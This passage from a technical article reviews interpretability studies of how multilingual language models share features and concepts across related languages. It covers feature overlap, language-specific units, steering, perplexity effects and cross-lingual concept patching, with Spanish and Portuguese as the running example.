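which is zero if the swap changes nothing. They also counted how often the most likely next token changed. The table gives the range over the layers they tested.

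| Model | Active features shared between languages | Swaps that changed the most likely next token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 9–18% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 5–13% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 17–36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 13–38% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 18–63% |

Gemma shared by far the most features, but swapping them often changed its prediction. Much of this effect comes from the number of feature strengths replaced, which was about 114 per swap in Gemma and only about seven in Llama. Per feature, swapping disturbed the layers that shared over 60% of their features (all but one in Gemma) about as much as the layers that shared under 15%. But if Gemma's shared features were interchangeable, replacing all of them should still have had little effect.

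A control experiment helps explain Gemma's result. When Bogdanov and Huang took the donor from a different mathematics problem, swaps at one of Gemma's layers were no more disruptive per feature than swaps within the same problem (0.0081 compared with 0.0088). They attribute this to Gemma sharing about 90% of its features between problems. Because two unrelated problems overlap this much, a 90% overlap between two languages is not evidence of shared mathematical content in this model. In most of the other models and layers they checked, donors from a different problem were more disruptive.

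On inspection, the features that the languages shared most consistently marked how a solution is organized. Some fired on the punctuation at the end of an answer. Another fired on the word that introduces the answer, such as "ist" in German and "es" in Spanish, and on the colon that introduces it in Chinese.

They also trained a second kind of SAE, with an objective that rewards similar features for hidden states from the same problem, whatever the language. This raised the similarity between languages at nearly every layer, but it made swaps less disruptive per feature at only 39 of 78 layers. Those 39 included all 25 Qwen layers and none of the 16 Gemma layers, where swaps became more disruptive. Researchers can therefore train an SAE to find more similarity between two languages without making the features more interchangeable.

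The experiment's failures are hard to attribute to language because the model wrote each solution separately. The token 50 places from the end might belong to a multiplication in Spanish and to a sum in German, and a swap would then disturb the prediction because the two hidden states come from different steps. The comparison within a single language does not control for this, since it paired each solution with itself and changed nothing. Swapping between two different Spanish solutions to the same problem would show how much disruption comes from wording and position alone. Bogdanov and Huang also don't report results by language pair, so it is unknown whether Spanish and French, the two Romance languages in the set, were more interchangeable than Spanish and Chinese.

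### The comparisons for Spanish and Portuguese

Together, these experiments suggest a design for Spanish and Portuguese. The table applies it to a Spanish sentence about dinner, with invented similarities.

| Spanish sentence compared with | In common | Invented similarity |
|---|---|---|
| a Spanish paraphrase | meaning, language, some words | 0.65 |
| its Portuguese translation | meaning, language family, many tokens | 0.60 |
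| an unrelated Portuguese sentence | language family, some tokens | 0.30 |
| its Chinese translation | meaning | 0.40 |
| an unrelated Chinese sentence | almost nothing | 0.15 |

Subtracting the similarity between unrelated sentences removes what any Spanish and Portuguese texts would share. The gain from translation is then 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 for Portuguese and 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 for Chinese, so most of the Portuguese gain would not depend on the language being related to Spanish. If the gain for Chinese were only 0.05, a shared concept would be a poor explanation of the Portuguese result, assuming the model handles Chinese well.

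The Spanish paraphrase shows how much rewording a sentence lowers the similarity within one language. If the Portuguese translation scores about as high, translating the sentence has lowered the similarity no more than rewording it. The investigator should also translate the paraphrase, because a high similarity between that translation and the original Spanish sentence is harder to explain by spelling. The verb in "Minha mãe preparou o jantar" (my mother prepared dinner) closely matches the one in Spanish "Mi madre preparó la cena", but the verb in "Minha mãe fez o jantar" (my mother made dinner) does not.

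The unrelated Portuguese sentences should match the translations in length and, as far as possible, in how many tokens they share with the Spanish original. Otherwise the gain for Portuguese will include the effect of shared tokens. Writing the Portuguese in Cyrillic would remove the shared tokens, but the model has hardly ever seen such text. Karne cites evidence that a language normally written in another script activates a largely different set of features when it is written in Latin letters. French is a more natural control, since it belongs to the same family as Spanish but shares fewer identically spelled words with it.

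Even when two languages activate similar sets of features, the overlap does not identify a DINNER feature. To find candidates, an investigator can keep the features that fire on the dinner sentence in Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, and discard those that also fire on unrelated sentences. Requiring a feature to recur under several conditions shortens the list considerably. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, reports between 45 and 206 consistent features in Gemma 3 for each of four combinations of source, target and prompt language in translation, but only 22 that occurred in all four. An investigator can check 22 features by hand and then test them by intervention.

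## Steering towards one language and measuring the effect on its relatives

Finding the same features active in Spanish and Portuguese does not show what those features do, so researchers test them by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the model's activations and observing what changes. Most steering experiments that compare related languages change the language of the text rather than a concept such as DINNER, but they can still help test explanations for spillover. If a model handles the Romance languages partly as a group, steering towards Portuguese should affect Spanish more than it affects Japanese.

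### Finding the units that belong to a language

An investigator first needs features or neurons that respond mainly to one language. The usual method is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tianyi Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024 to find language-specific neurons. Let *p*_k be the proportion of tokens in language *k* on which a unit is active. Dividing each proportion by their sum gives values *q*_k that add up to 1, and the score is their entropy:

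LAPE = −Σ *q*_k ln *q*_k.

The score is 0 if the unit is active in only one language. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, if the unit is equally active in all of them. The table gives three invented features.

| Feature | Spanish | Portuguese | Japanese | Values of *q* | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 0.80, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.60 |
| B | 36% | 36% | 8% | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.95 |
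| C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |

The result depends on which languages a study includes. Without the Portuguese texts, feature B would score 0.47 and could be mistaken for a Spanish feature, although it responds to Portuguese just as often. A study that compares Spanish only with English and Japanese could easily make this mistake.

Tang and colleagues discarded neurons that were rarely active in any language and kept the 1% with the lowest scores. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie and colleagues adapted the method to SAE features in Llama 3.2 1B, using 15 languages. SAE features are active much less often than neurons, so the researchers used a different filter, keeping a feature only if it was active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the text samples for at least one language. They then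 assigned the feature to every language in which it was active at least half as often as in the language where it was active most often. By this rule, feature A belongs to Spanish alone, B to Spanish and Portuguese, and C to all three.

The method finds features that are active almost everywhere in a language's text, such as those for common endings or function words. A DINNER feature would fail the filter because few sentences mention dinner. The method also excludes from the Spanish set any feature that is nearly as active in Portuguese, so the Spanish and Portuguese sets contain only features that distinguish the two languages.

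The 540 features that belonged to a single language were mostly in the middle and late layers, as were those shared by two to eight languages. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. This fits the three-stage picture, in which languages separate again towards the output. The Romance languages had particularly similar sets of shared features, as did Russian and Bulgarian.

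Some of the single-language features also fire in other languages, even though they passed the test for one language. One Portuguese feature in layer 7 was active in nearly all the Portuguese samples from one dataset, but it fired most strongly on words for Brazil and Brazilians in other languages, such as French and Italian. A Turkish feature in layer 10 fired most strongly on Italian verb endings.

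### Steering equations

To steer with a feature, Andrylie and colleagues added its direction *d* to the model's activity *x* at every token:

*x*′ = *x* + *α* *a*_max *d*.

Here *a*_max is the feature's highest activation in the multilingual texts, and *α* sets the size of the change. A positive *α* activates the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The researchers changed all the features of a language at once, across many layers.

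Suppose a Portuguese feature has a maximum strength of 10. With *α* = 0.1, its strength rises by 1 on every token. This is a modest change on a Portuguese token where the strength was already 4, but on a Spanish token where it was 0, it switches on a feature that is normally absent. Suppression has a similar side effect, because subtracting 1 from a strength of 0 pushes the activity into a range that may never have occurred in the model.

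The other common method needs no features. It takes the difference between the centroids (average hidden states) of two languages. If *μ*_target and *μ*_source are the centroids at some layer, the mean-difference vector is Δ = *μ*_target − *μ*_source, and the steered hidden state is

*h*′ = *h* + *α* Δ / |Δ|.

Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues use a version of this in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*. They steer along *r*_target − *r*_source, where the language vector *r* is a language's centroid minus the average over all languages. The average cancels out, so the direction is the same as the mean-difference vector computed from the same texts. The average does matter when the prompt is already in the target language, because they then add *r*_target alone.

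These equations suggest when steering might confuse related languages. Suppose the language vectors have two numbers each:

| Language | *r* |
|---|---|
| Spanish | (5, 1) |
| Portuguese | (5, −1) |
| Japanese | (−10, 0) |

Steering a Japanese prompt towards Portuguese uses the direction of (15, −1), and steering it towards Spanish uses (15, 1). The cosine between these directions is 0.99, so both mostly push the model towards what Spanish and Portuguese share. Steering a Spanish prompt towards Portuguese uses (0, −2), which contains only the difference between the two languages. Dividing this vector by its length makes the small difference as strong a push as any other. By this reasoning, a model steered towards Portuguese should be more likely to produce Spanish by mistake from a Japanese prompt than from a Spanish one, as long as the difference vector is accurate.

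### Families of language vectors

Real language vectors group partly by family. Sterz and colleagues found that French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese clustered together in Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, and that Spanish and Portuguese consistently had the most similar vectors. Family explains only part of the grouping, since in Llama, Chinese was also next to Japanese, which borrows Chinese characters and many words, and in Qwen, Chinese was near Hindi, Bengali and Tamil.

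*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering in 32 languages, also reports that steering directions cluster by family. It finds language-specific structure mainly in about the second half of the layers in the 32-layer models it tested. For Spanish and Portuguese, neither clustering result can separate the effect of family from that of shared spelling, because each centroid averages over tokens the two languages share.

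### What Portuguese features do to Spanish text

Andrylie and colleagues measured the effect of steering by its effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *P*(token | preceding text)).

A perplexity of 25 means that, on average, the model predicts as poorly as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Suppressing a language's features mainly raised perplexity in that language. Activating them had little effect on perplexity in that language but sometimes raised it sharply in others.

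Activating the Portuguese features in Llama 3.2 1B with *α* = 0.1 raised perplexity by 322.5 in Spanish, 140.9 in Italian and 128.8 in Turkish, but by only 6.5 in Japanese. This is not clearly a family effect, because Turkish is unrelated to Portuguese and its perplexity rose almost as much as Italian's.

Raw increases in perplexity are misleading because the languages start from different levels. Halving the probability of every token doubles perplexity, which adds 20 for a language that starts at 20 but 60 for one that starts at 60. The natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old perplexity avoids this problem because it equals the average rise in surprisal per token. The baseline perplexities below come from a similar experiment on the same model, so the ratios are approximate.

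| Features activated | Language measured | Normal perplexity | Increase | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Spanish | 25.2 | 322.5 | 13.8 | 2.62 |
| Portuguese | Italian | 20.6 | 140.9 | 7.9 | 2.06 |
| Portuguese | Turkish | 61.5 | 128.8 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| Portuguese | Japanese | 32.7 | 6.5 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Spanish | Portuguese | 28.3 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 0.24 |

Italian and Turkish no longer look alike, since perplexity rose nearly eightfold in Italian and threefold in Turkish. Among these four languages, it rose most in the relatives of Portuguese, but it rose much more in Turkish than in Japanese, perhaps because Turkish, like Portuguese, uses the Latin alphabet. Even log ratios are only roughly comparable across languages, because a tokenizer may split the same sentence into more tokens in Turkish than in Spanish.

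The appendix also has results for Gemma 2 2B, again with *α* = 0.1. This table shows the increase in perplexity, with the largest values given only as powers of ten.

| Features activated | Spanish | Portuguese | Italian | French | Turkish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −1.7 | 22.7 | 62.9 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Portuguese | 10³ | 0.5 | 873.7 | 787.3 | 14.8 | 13.6 |
| Italian | 10³ | 10³ | 0.6 | 10³ | 52.3 | 20.9 |
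| French | 10⁴ | 10⁴ | 10⁴ | −0.1 | 909.9 | 22.4 |

The language-family pattern is clearer here. Portuguese features raised perplexity at least 50 times as much in the other Romance languages as in Turkish or Japanese, and ordinary differences in starting perplexity could hardly explain that. But the pattern has large exceptions outside the table. Italian features raised perplexity by 625 in Vietnamese and 430 in Bulgarian, compared with 25 in German.

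Steering with neurons instead of features had much smaller effects. In Llama, activating the Portuguese neurons at the same *α* raised perplexity by about 8% in Spanish, 5% in Japanese and 2% in Italian. Spanish was again the most affected, but Italian was less affected than Japanese.

### Why the effect is lopsided

In Llama, the Portuguese features multiplied Spanish perplexity by almost 14, while the Spanish features raised Portuguese perplexity by only about a quarter. The simpler explanation for this gap is that the two sets of features were steered at different strengths, though it could also mean that Spanish depends on Portuguese more than the reverse.

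The total steering strength depends on *α*, on how many features a language has and on how strong those features can become. The SAEs for Llama were trained on text in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and Andrylie and colleagues found fewer language-specific features for these five languages than for the others, which included Portuguese. In a separate experiment, they used *α* = 0.5 to make the model write Spanish but only 0.2 for Portuguese, which also suggests that the same *α* has a weaker effect for Spanish.

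Gemma's results are similar. Activating the Spanish features did far less damage to the other Romance languages than activating the Portuguese, Italian or French features did. Suppressing the Spanish features also raised Spanish perplexity by only 11.3, whereas suppressing the Portuguese features raised Portuguese perplexity by about 1,000. The imbalance therefore seems to be a property of the Spanish feature set in general, not of the relationship between Spanish and Portuguese. Gemma's SAEs were trained mainly on English, so the mix of languages in the Llama SAEs' training data cannot fully explain the imbalance.

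For a fairer comparison, an investigator could scale the two sets so that the vectors they add have the same total length, or so that suppressing each set harms its own language equally. The investigator could then compare each set's effect on the other language.

### Disruption is not transfer

A large rise in Spanish perplexity when Portuguese features are activated shows that those features can interfere with Spanish. It does not show that the model normally uses them to process Spanish text, or that anything it knows in Portuguese has become available in Spanish. The last claim would require evidence that activating the Portuguese features makes the model better at Spanish.

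Activating the neurons for Spanish or Portuguese in Llama did not improve perplexity in the other language. The Portuguese neurons lowered Portuguese perplexity by 1.1 but raised Spanish perplexity by 2.1, and the Spanish neurons lowered Spanish perplexity by 0.4 but raised Portuguese perplexity by 0.2. *Language Arithmetics* found gains within language families, but it measured performance on tasks, so perplexity alone cannot show whether steering towards one language helps its relatives.

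The damage might even come from the similarity of the two languages. After "Mi madre preparó la", the Portuguese features could raise the probability of a Portuguese continuation, which fits the sentence well enough to compete with "cena". In a Japanese sentence, the preceding text makes a Portuguese word much less likely. An investigator could test this by checking which tokens gain probability. The features are pulling the model towards Portuguese if these are mostly Portuguese words, but the steering has just broken the prediction if they are random fragments.

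Suppression gives a better idea of which features a model needs for a language, and the results provide little evidence of a common Romance mechanism. In Gemma, suppressing the Portuguese features raised perplexity by 8.6 in Spanish, 5.2 in Italian and 5.3 in Japanese. In the Slavic pair, by contrast, suppressing the Russian features raised perplexity by 10.4 in Bulgarian but only 3.2 in Russian. Andrylie and colleagues saw a similar effect on Bulgarian in Llama and suggest that the shared alphabet may be responsible.

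They also tested Llama on XWinograd, in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to and guessing is right about half the time. Suppressing the Portuguese features in layers 3 to 13 lowered accuracy in Portuguese from 66% to 60% and left French at about its usual level (67% compared with 65%). The Portuguese drop is only about two standard errors, and the test did not include Spanish. Suppressing the features in every layer lowered accuracy in all six tested languages, including Japanese and Chinese, to around chance or below. Judging by perplexity, the damage should have been mostly limited to Portuguese. Harm to a related language is therefore weak evidence of a special link between the two languages unless unrelated languages are largely unaffected.

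### When the output comes out in the wrong language

A more direct test is to let the model write and see which language it uses. Language confusion, which occurs even without steering, is the failure to answer in the language the user requested or implied. When asked a question in French and told to answer in German, Llama 3.1 answered in French. Sterz and colleagues scored models by the proportion of lines that an automatic language identifier assigned to the requested language. Llama scored 91% when the prompts were in English. On another test, with prompts in seven other languages, it scored 33%, partly because it tended to stay in the language of the prompt.

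Their steering method raised the second figure to 94%. In a test on Qwen, the method worked best when applied in every layer, and leaving out one of the first two layers weakened it the most. The table shows its effect on Spanish and Portuguese answers to English prompts.

| Model | Spanish, no steering | Spanish, steered | Portuguese, no steering | Portuguese, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.6% | 98.6% | 91.9% | 97.0% |
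| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.7% | 95.9% | 88.6% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0% | 97.6% | 91.0% | 95.2% |

Portuguese does slightly worse than Spanish in all three steered models, as one would expect if some of its lines came out in Spanish. But the scores only count lines in the wrong language, without identifying that language. With English prompts, many of those lines may well be in English. None of the tests used a Spanish prompt with Portuguese as the target language.

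Sterz and colleagues trained a version of the method on 18 languages, including Spanish, Portuguese and French, but left out Italian, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese. This allows a small test of transfer between related languages. If the training had carried over especially well within a family, Italian should have scored higher than the other three. It scored 97% to 99% across the three models, about the same as Korean, but scores this high leave little room for a difference.

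*CLaS-Bench* comes closer to testing Spanish against Portuguese, because its 70 questions appear in all 32 languages and the researchers steered every one towards each target. They combined the proportion of outputs in the target language, *F*, with a rating of how relevant the answers were, *R*:

*S* = 2*FR* / (*F* + *R*).

In Llama 3.1 8B, mean-difference steering had the highest average score, 84.5%, compared with 80.1% for LAPE neurons and about 67% for asking for the language. It scored 94.7% for Spanish and 95.8% for Portuguese. Since *R* cannot exceed 1, *F* must be at least *S* / (2 − *S*), which is 92% for Portuguese. At most about 180 of the 2,240 outputs can therefore have been in a language other than Portuguese. But only 70 of the questions were in Spanish, so the model could have failed to answer any of them in Portuguese and still scored 95.8%.

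Some other closely related languages scored lower. With LAPE neurons, Danish scored 53.7%, Norwegian 69.5% and Swedish 89.8%, while Slovak scored 65.9% and Czech 89.1%. Danish and Slovak could have scored low because the output slipped into Norwegian and Czech, or because the model writes Danish and Slovak less well. Spanish and Portuguese both scored at least 94% with the same method, so having a close relative does not by itself make a language hard to steer towards.

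Neither study's scores, then, show output slipping from Spanish into Portuguese or the reverse. Andrylie and colleagues' writing experiment could not have shown it either, because they counted a text as changed if it contained any meaningful piece of a language other than English. When they steered Llama with the Portuguese features and no prompt, 17 of 100 texts changed, but a text in Spanish would also have counted.

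An investigator can measure slipping by asking the same questions in Spanish, Portuguese, English and Japanese, steering each towards Portuguese, and recording how many answers come out in each language. The language identifier needs checking first. *CLaS-Bench* uses fastText, which recognized 97.4% of Spanish paragraphs but only 93.6% of Portuguese ones in a test by Andrylie and colleagues, so some apparent failures could be the identifier's errors. A line such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" is correct in both languages, so it has no single right label. Counting words that exist in only one of the two languages, such as Spanish "ayer" and Portuguese "ontem" for "yesterday", would be more reliable.

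## Moving a concept or a grammatical property into another language

To find out whether a model represents DINNER the same way in Spanish and Portuguese, an investigator needs to do the opposite of steering towards Portuguese, changing the concept and leaving the output language alone. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called cross-lingual concept patching. Körner and colleagues later used it in the MILL and SKIRT example.

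### How concept patching works

The method uses prompts that ask for the translation of a single word after five worked examples. For MILL and SKIRT, the steps are:

1. Give the model a prompt that asks for the English translation of Spanish "molino" (mill). Record the hidden state at the last token of "molino", in layer *j* and every later layer.
2. Do the same with prompts that translate the word for "mill" between other languages, such as from Polish to Russian, and average the hidden states layer by layer.
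3. Give the model a prompt that asks for the French translation of Estonian "seelik" (skirt). At the last token of "seelik", replace the hidden state with the average, again in layer *j* and every later layer.
4. Let the model write its answer.

The prompts about mills are the donors, and the prompt about a skirt is the target. With *n* donors, the replacement in each layer *k* from *j* onwards is

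*h*_target,k ← (*h*₁,k + *h*₂,k + … + *h*_n,k) / *n*.

With a single donor that translates from Spanish to English, the answer shows what the patch has changed:

| Answer | Concept | Language | Changed by the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| jupe | SKIRT | French | nothing |
| skirt | SKIRT | English | language |
| mill | MILL | English | concept and language |
| moulin | MILL | French | concept |

The donors and the target have to differ in both concept and language. If they were all about mills, the model would write "moulin" with or without the patch. If a donor translated into French, as the target does, the patch might carry the French word "moulin" instead of its meaning. When no donor contains any French, the model has to supply the French word itself.

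The result also depends on which token is patched. Dumas and colleagues first patched the last token of the whole prompt in Llama 2 7B, one layer at a time. The donor prompt was for translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt was for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Patching any of the first 12 layers had little effect, and the model still wrote the Chinese word for "lemon". Patching the next few layers made it write "limone", Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 16 it wrote "libro", Italian for "book". So at this token, the model determines the output language in earlier layers than the concept. Patching this token did not produce the Chinese word for "book" at any layer. The model wrote that word when Dumas and colleagues instead patched the word being translated and replaced all layers from *j* onwards, as in the steps above.

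Even this does not prove that the languages share a concept. The model could have a separate representation of BOOK for German, along with a routine for translating German into Chinese. Averaging over languages tests this possibility. Suppose the hidden state for a concept is the sum of a concept part *z*_C and a language part *z*_ℓ. The average over *n* languages is then

*z*_C + (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*_n) / *n*,

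which leaves the concept intact and blends only the language parts. If each language had its own unrelated code for BOOK, the average would be a mixture that matched none of them, and translation should suffer.

When Dumas and colleagues averaged over donors with five different input languages, including Spanish, the probability of the correct Chinese word rose. Averaging several donors with the same pair of languages did not raise it, so the improvement came from mixing languages and not just from using more examples. They found the same improvement in several other models, including Aya 23 8B. In another test, Llama 2 defined the patched concepts about as well as it defined ordinary words. The concepts were simple and mostly easy to picture, so the results may not extend to abstract words or words with several senses.

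### Shared concepts during training

Körner and colleagues applied the method to 26 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of EuroLLM-1.7B, using 256 pairs of concepts drawn from 398 nouns. They chose pairs whose two concepts shared no word in any of the languages. The French "moulin" illustrates the method, but the output languages in the main experiment were English, Russian and Chinese.

The experiment compared three sets of donor prompts. The main set translated between languages other than English that did not appear in the target prompt. For a target that translated from French to English, this gave 42 language pairs. The other two sets were controls. One copied English words, and the other used the same two languages as the target.

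The English control tests whether shared concepts appear late in training. If EuroLLM had first learned separate concepts for each language and merged them afterwards, donors in English, its main training language, should have become effective before the mixed donors did. For English output, the English donors started ahead, but the mixed donors were close behind. For Russian and Chinese output, the English donors were never better. The shared concepts therefore seem to form early.

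Patching from donors in the same two languages as the target did no better than ordinary translation, and it did worse for languages with little training data. This suggests that some information about the original word remains after the patch.

### Translating instead of copying

Mixed donors gave the right word at least as often as ordinary translation for most language pairs, but this comparison can be misleading. Körner and colleagues also read the model's answers and found that, in ordinary translation from French to English, EuroLLM copied words such as "coin" and "course" (the correct answer for "course" in the word list was "racing"). The model had learned to copy words by the second checkpoint, and early in training it often did so even when the prompt asked for a translation. Other answers were marked wrong only because the list had a single translation for each word. French "femme",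 for example, means both "woman" and "wife", but only "wife" was on the list.

Patching changed the translation of "tour" to "tower", and it had a similar effect on other ambiguous words. French "avocat", which can mean a lawyer or an avocado, was translated as "avocado" without the patch and "attorney" with it. The translation of Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow".

Much of this follows from the choice of donors. When the target translates from French to English, no donor contains French, so the patch for TOWER comes from words such as Spanish "torre", and the patch for ATTORNEY from words such as "abogado", which does not mean "avocado". The patch gives the model a less ambiguous word to work from and removes the French spelling that it would otherwise copy. Körner and colleagues conclude that some of the apparent improvement reflects a change in behavior, not a better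 ability to translate. The same effect could explain part of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found, since a German word with two senses usually shares only one of them with the other donor languages.

The patched answers are still good evidence of shared concepts, because the model can write "tower" only if the donors' hidden states carry that meaning. But the gain in accuracy does not measure how well the languages share a concept. Wrong answers can also carry part of a concept. When native speakers classified the errors, they judged more of them close (such as "dress" for "skirt") than completely wrong. Patching worked worst for rare words, so common words are a better place to start.

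### Why copying matters more for Spanish and Portuguese

A Spanish word copied into Portuguese is right whenever the two languages spell it the same way, as with "biblioteca", "casa" (house) and "mesa" (table), whereas a French word copied into English is often wrong. Copying would therefore raise the score for ordinary translation and could make patching look harmful when it is not.

Suppose a word list contains 80 identical cognates and 20 false friends. A model that copied every word would score 80%. If a patch from Chinese and Russian donors produced the right Portuguese word 75% of the time, patching would seem to lower accuracy by five points, even though only the patched answers required the model to get from a meaning to a Portuguese word. A list of mostly false friends would instead favor patching, because copying would nearly always fail.

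Scoring is also harder when translations look alike. Dumas and colleagues measured the probability of a word's first token and compared only words with no first tokens in common. Spanish "libro" and Portuguese "livro" (book) may begin with the same token, so this rule could exclude them. It would certainly exclude "mesa" (table), which is spelled the same in both languages. Comparing whole words, as Körner and colleagues did, distinguishes "libro" from "livro" but doesn't show which language "mesa" belongs to. The clearest cases are translations that look different, such as "ventana" and "janela" (window). Donors for DINNER should also exclude Italian, because its word for dinner is "cena", the same as in Spanish.

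Languages with different scripts avoid the copying problem. Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026), in *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, used concept patching to compare models trained on English and Japanese. In each donor prompt, the model copied a Japanese word, and in the target prompt, it had to translate a different Japanese word into English. A standard model wrote the donor's concept in English 39.8% of the time, averaged over the layers at which the patch could start. A second model, trained with a one-sentence Japanese summary before each English document, did so 58.8% of the time. Adding the same summaries as separate documents gave 37.2%.

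Training text that puts the same content side by side in two languages therefore seems to help a model share concepts between them, even when the languages don't share spelling. So if patching works better between Spanish and Portuguese than between Spanish and Japanese, the reason might be the training documents rather than how closely the languages are related.

### Telling a change of language from a transfer of content

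A patch can make a model's output more like the expected answer just by changing its language. Qian and Scherrer separated this effect from a transfer of content by varying the sentence that supplied the patch. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, such as well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to English. They then changed the hidden state at the last token of the failing prompt, using one of four patches:

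- the hidden state from the successful prompt for the same sentence
- the hidden state from a successful prompt for a different sentence
- the average over all the successful prompts
- the difference between the average successful and average failing prompts, which they added instead of replacing the hidden state

Only the first patch contains the content of the sentence being translated. If all four patches have the same effect, that effect does not depend on the content.

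In Gemma 3 4B, they first tested cases where the successful prompt asked for English and the failing one for another language. They scored the output's similarity to the correct English translation from 0 to 100, and measured how many points each patch added over the unpatched output. Between layers 15 and 16, the gain jumped from 8.0 to 28.5 points with a patch from the same sentence, and from 7.8 to 28.5 with a patch from a different one. Nearly all of this improvement came from switching to English.

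When both prompts asked for the same language, no language switch was possible, so any advantage of the matching sentence had to come from its content. That advantage was 0.4 points at layer 16 and 4.4 points at layer 17. The difference was clearer in a multiple-choice reading test. Accuracy with patches from the same question rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with patches from other questions stayed at about 26%, close to guessing.

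In both Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, content took effect one layer after the switch to English. Dumas and colleagues found the same order in Llama 2, but they cite a study of factual recall by Constanza Fierro and colleagues that found the reverse, so the order may depend on the task.

The control is easy to apply to Spanish and Portuguese. If a patch from a Spanish sentence about dinner changes a Portuguese output, the investigator can repeat the patch with a Spanish sentence about an election. If both patches have the same effect, they moved something about Spanish, not the concept DINNER. If neither has an effect, the result is harder to interpret, because last-token patches rarely switched the output between sister languages even when the hidden states differed clearly.

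### Concept neurons found in Spanish text

In these experiments, the prompt specifies the output language. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) did not specify one in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*. They studied the multilingual model BLOOM-560M at several points in its training, using 200 concepts such as EARTHQUAKE and JOY. For each concept, they collected English Wikipedia sentences that did and did not contain it, and machine-translated them into the other languages. They ranked the model's neurons by how well their activity distinguished the two groups of sentences in one language.

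To test the Spanish neurons for a concept, the researchers held the top 500 at their typical activity for Spanish sentences containing that concept. They gave the model only a start-of-text marker and let it write 100 short texts.

After 10,000 training steps, the model wrote mostly Spanish, but also a good deal of English and Portuguese. After 400,000 steps, it wrote mostly English, but the printed examples were still about the right concept, such as a text about strong earthquakes in Japan. By then, neurons found using only Spanish text could influence what the model wrote about without making it write in Spanish.

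The Portuguese texts are direct evidence of spillover from Spanish, which Riemenschneider and Frank attribute to the closeness of the two languages, but they are weaker evidence of a shared concept. They were prominent at a stage when the neurons still mostly produced text in the language they were found in, so the model may simply not have separated Spanish from Portuguese well. One of the printed examples begins "Posteriormente se quem se hizo sentir", which is Spanish apart from "quem" (Portuguese for "who"), and an automatic language identifier has to give such a mixture a single label.

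BLOOM saw more English than any other language in training, so it would probably write a lot of English without a prompt anyway. The English texts therefore don't show that the concept itself is English either. Starting each text with a few Portuguese words would show whether the Spanish neurons can also make BLOOM write about the concept in Portuguese.

Overlap between neurons is further evidence of sharing. Late in training, two languages shared, on average, about a sixth of their top 500 neurons for a concept, with the most overlap in the middle layers. In a smaller model that the researchers trained on 16 languages, the neurons used for Romance and Germanic languages were more similar to each other than to those used for Bantu languages, although all of these languages use the Latin alphabet. A common alphabet therefore cannot explain the pattern, but the many words that Romance and Germanic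 languages share might.

BLOOM's concepts seem to start out tied to particular languages, whereas EuroLLM's already look shared at its early checkpoints. The two results may be compatible, because EuroLLM could have passed through a language-specific stage before its first checkpoint. It was trained on 4 trillion tokens, so its 26 checkpoints are about 150 billion tokens apart if they are evenly spaced.

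### Finding the direction that controls grammar

Sparse autoencoders have revealed features for grammatical number and gender that many languages share. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a property more directly, by training a direction so that changing the hidden state along that direction changes the model's output.

The search uses pairs of sentences that differ in one property, such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". The model should continue the first with "is" and the second with "are". Let *b* be a hidden state from the singular sentence, *s* the one at the same position in the plural sentence, and *a* a direction of length 1. DAS replaces *b* with

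*b*′ = *b* + (*s* · *a* − *b* · *a*) *a*.

Suppose *a* = (0.6, 0.8), *b* = (2, 1) and *s* = (6, 3). Then *b* · *a* = 2 and *s* · *a* = 6, so *b*′ = (2, 1) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.4, 4.2). The new hidden state *b*′ has the plural sentence's value along *a* and is otherwise unchanged. Training adjusts *a* until this replacement makes the model write "are" after the singular sentence.

To test whether the model uses the same direction for Portuguese, the researcher keeps the *a* learned from English and takes *b* and *s* from "O homem perto da mesa" (the man near the table) and "Os homens perto da mesa" (the men near the table). The direction carries over if the model now gives "são" (are) a higher probability than "é" (is). Unlike concept patching, this test doesn't insert a hidden state from an English sentence into the Portuguese run.

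*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) applied DAS to 15 languages, including Spanish, Portuguese and Galician, in four models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. It tested three constructions, but not every construction in every language.

| Construction | English example | Languages | Iberian languages included | Effect of distance |
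|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | The man/men near the cabinet is/are | 12 | Spanish, Portuguese, Galician | −0.43 to −0.58 |
| Pronoun gender | James/Mary lied because he/she | 13 | Spanish, Portuguese | −0.32 to −0.50 |
| Embedded question | I know that/what she saw the/. | 7 | none | −0.54 to −1.04 |

The embedded question tests whether the model expects an object. "I know that she saw" needs an object, while "I know what she saw" can end there.

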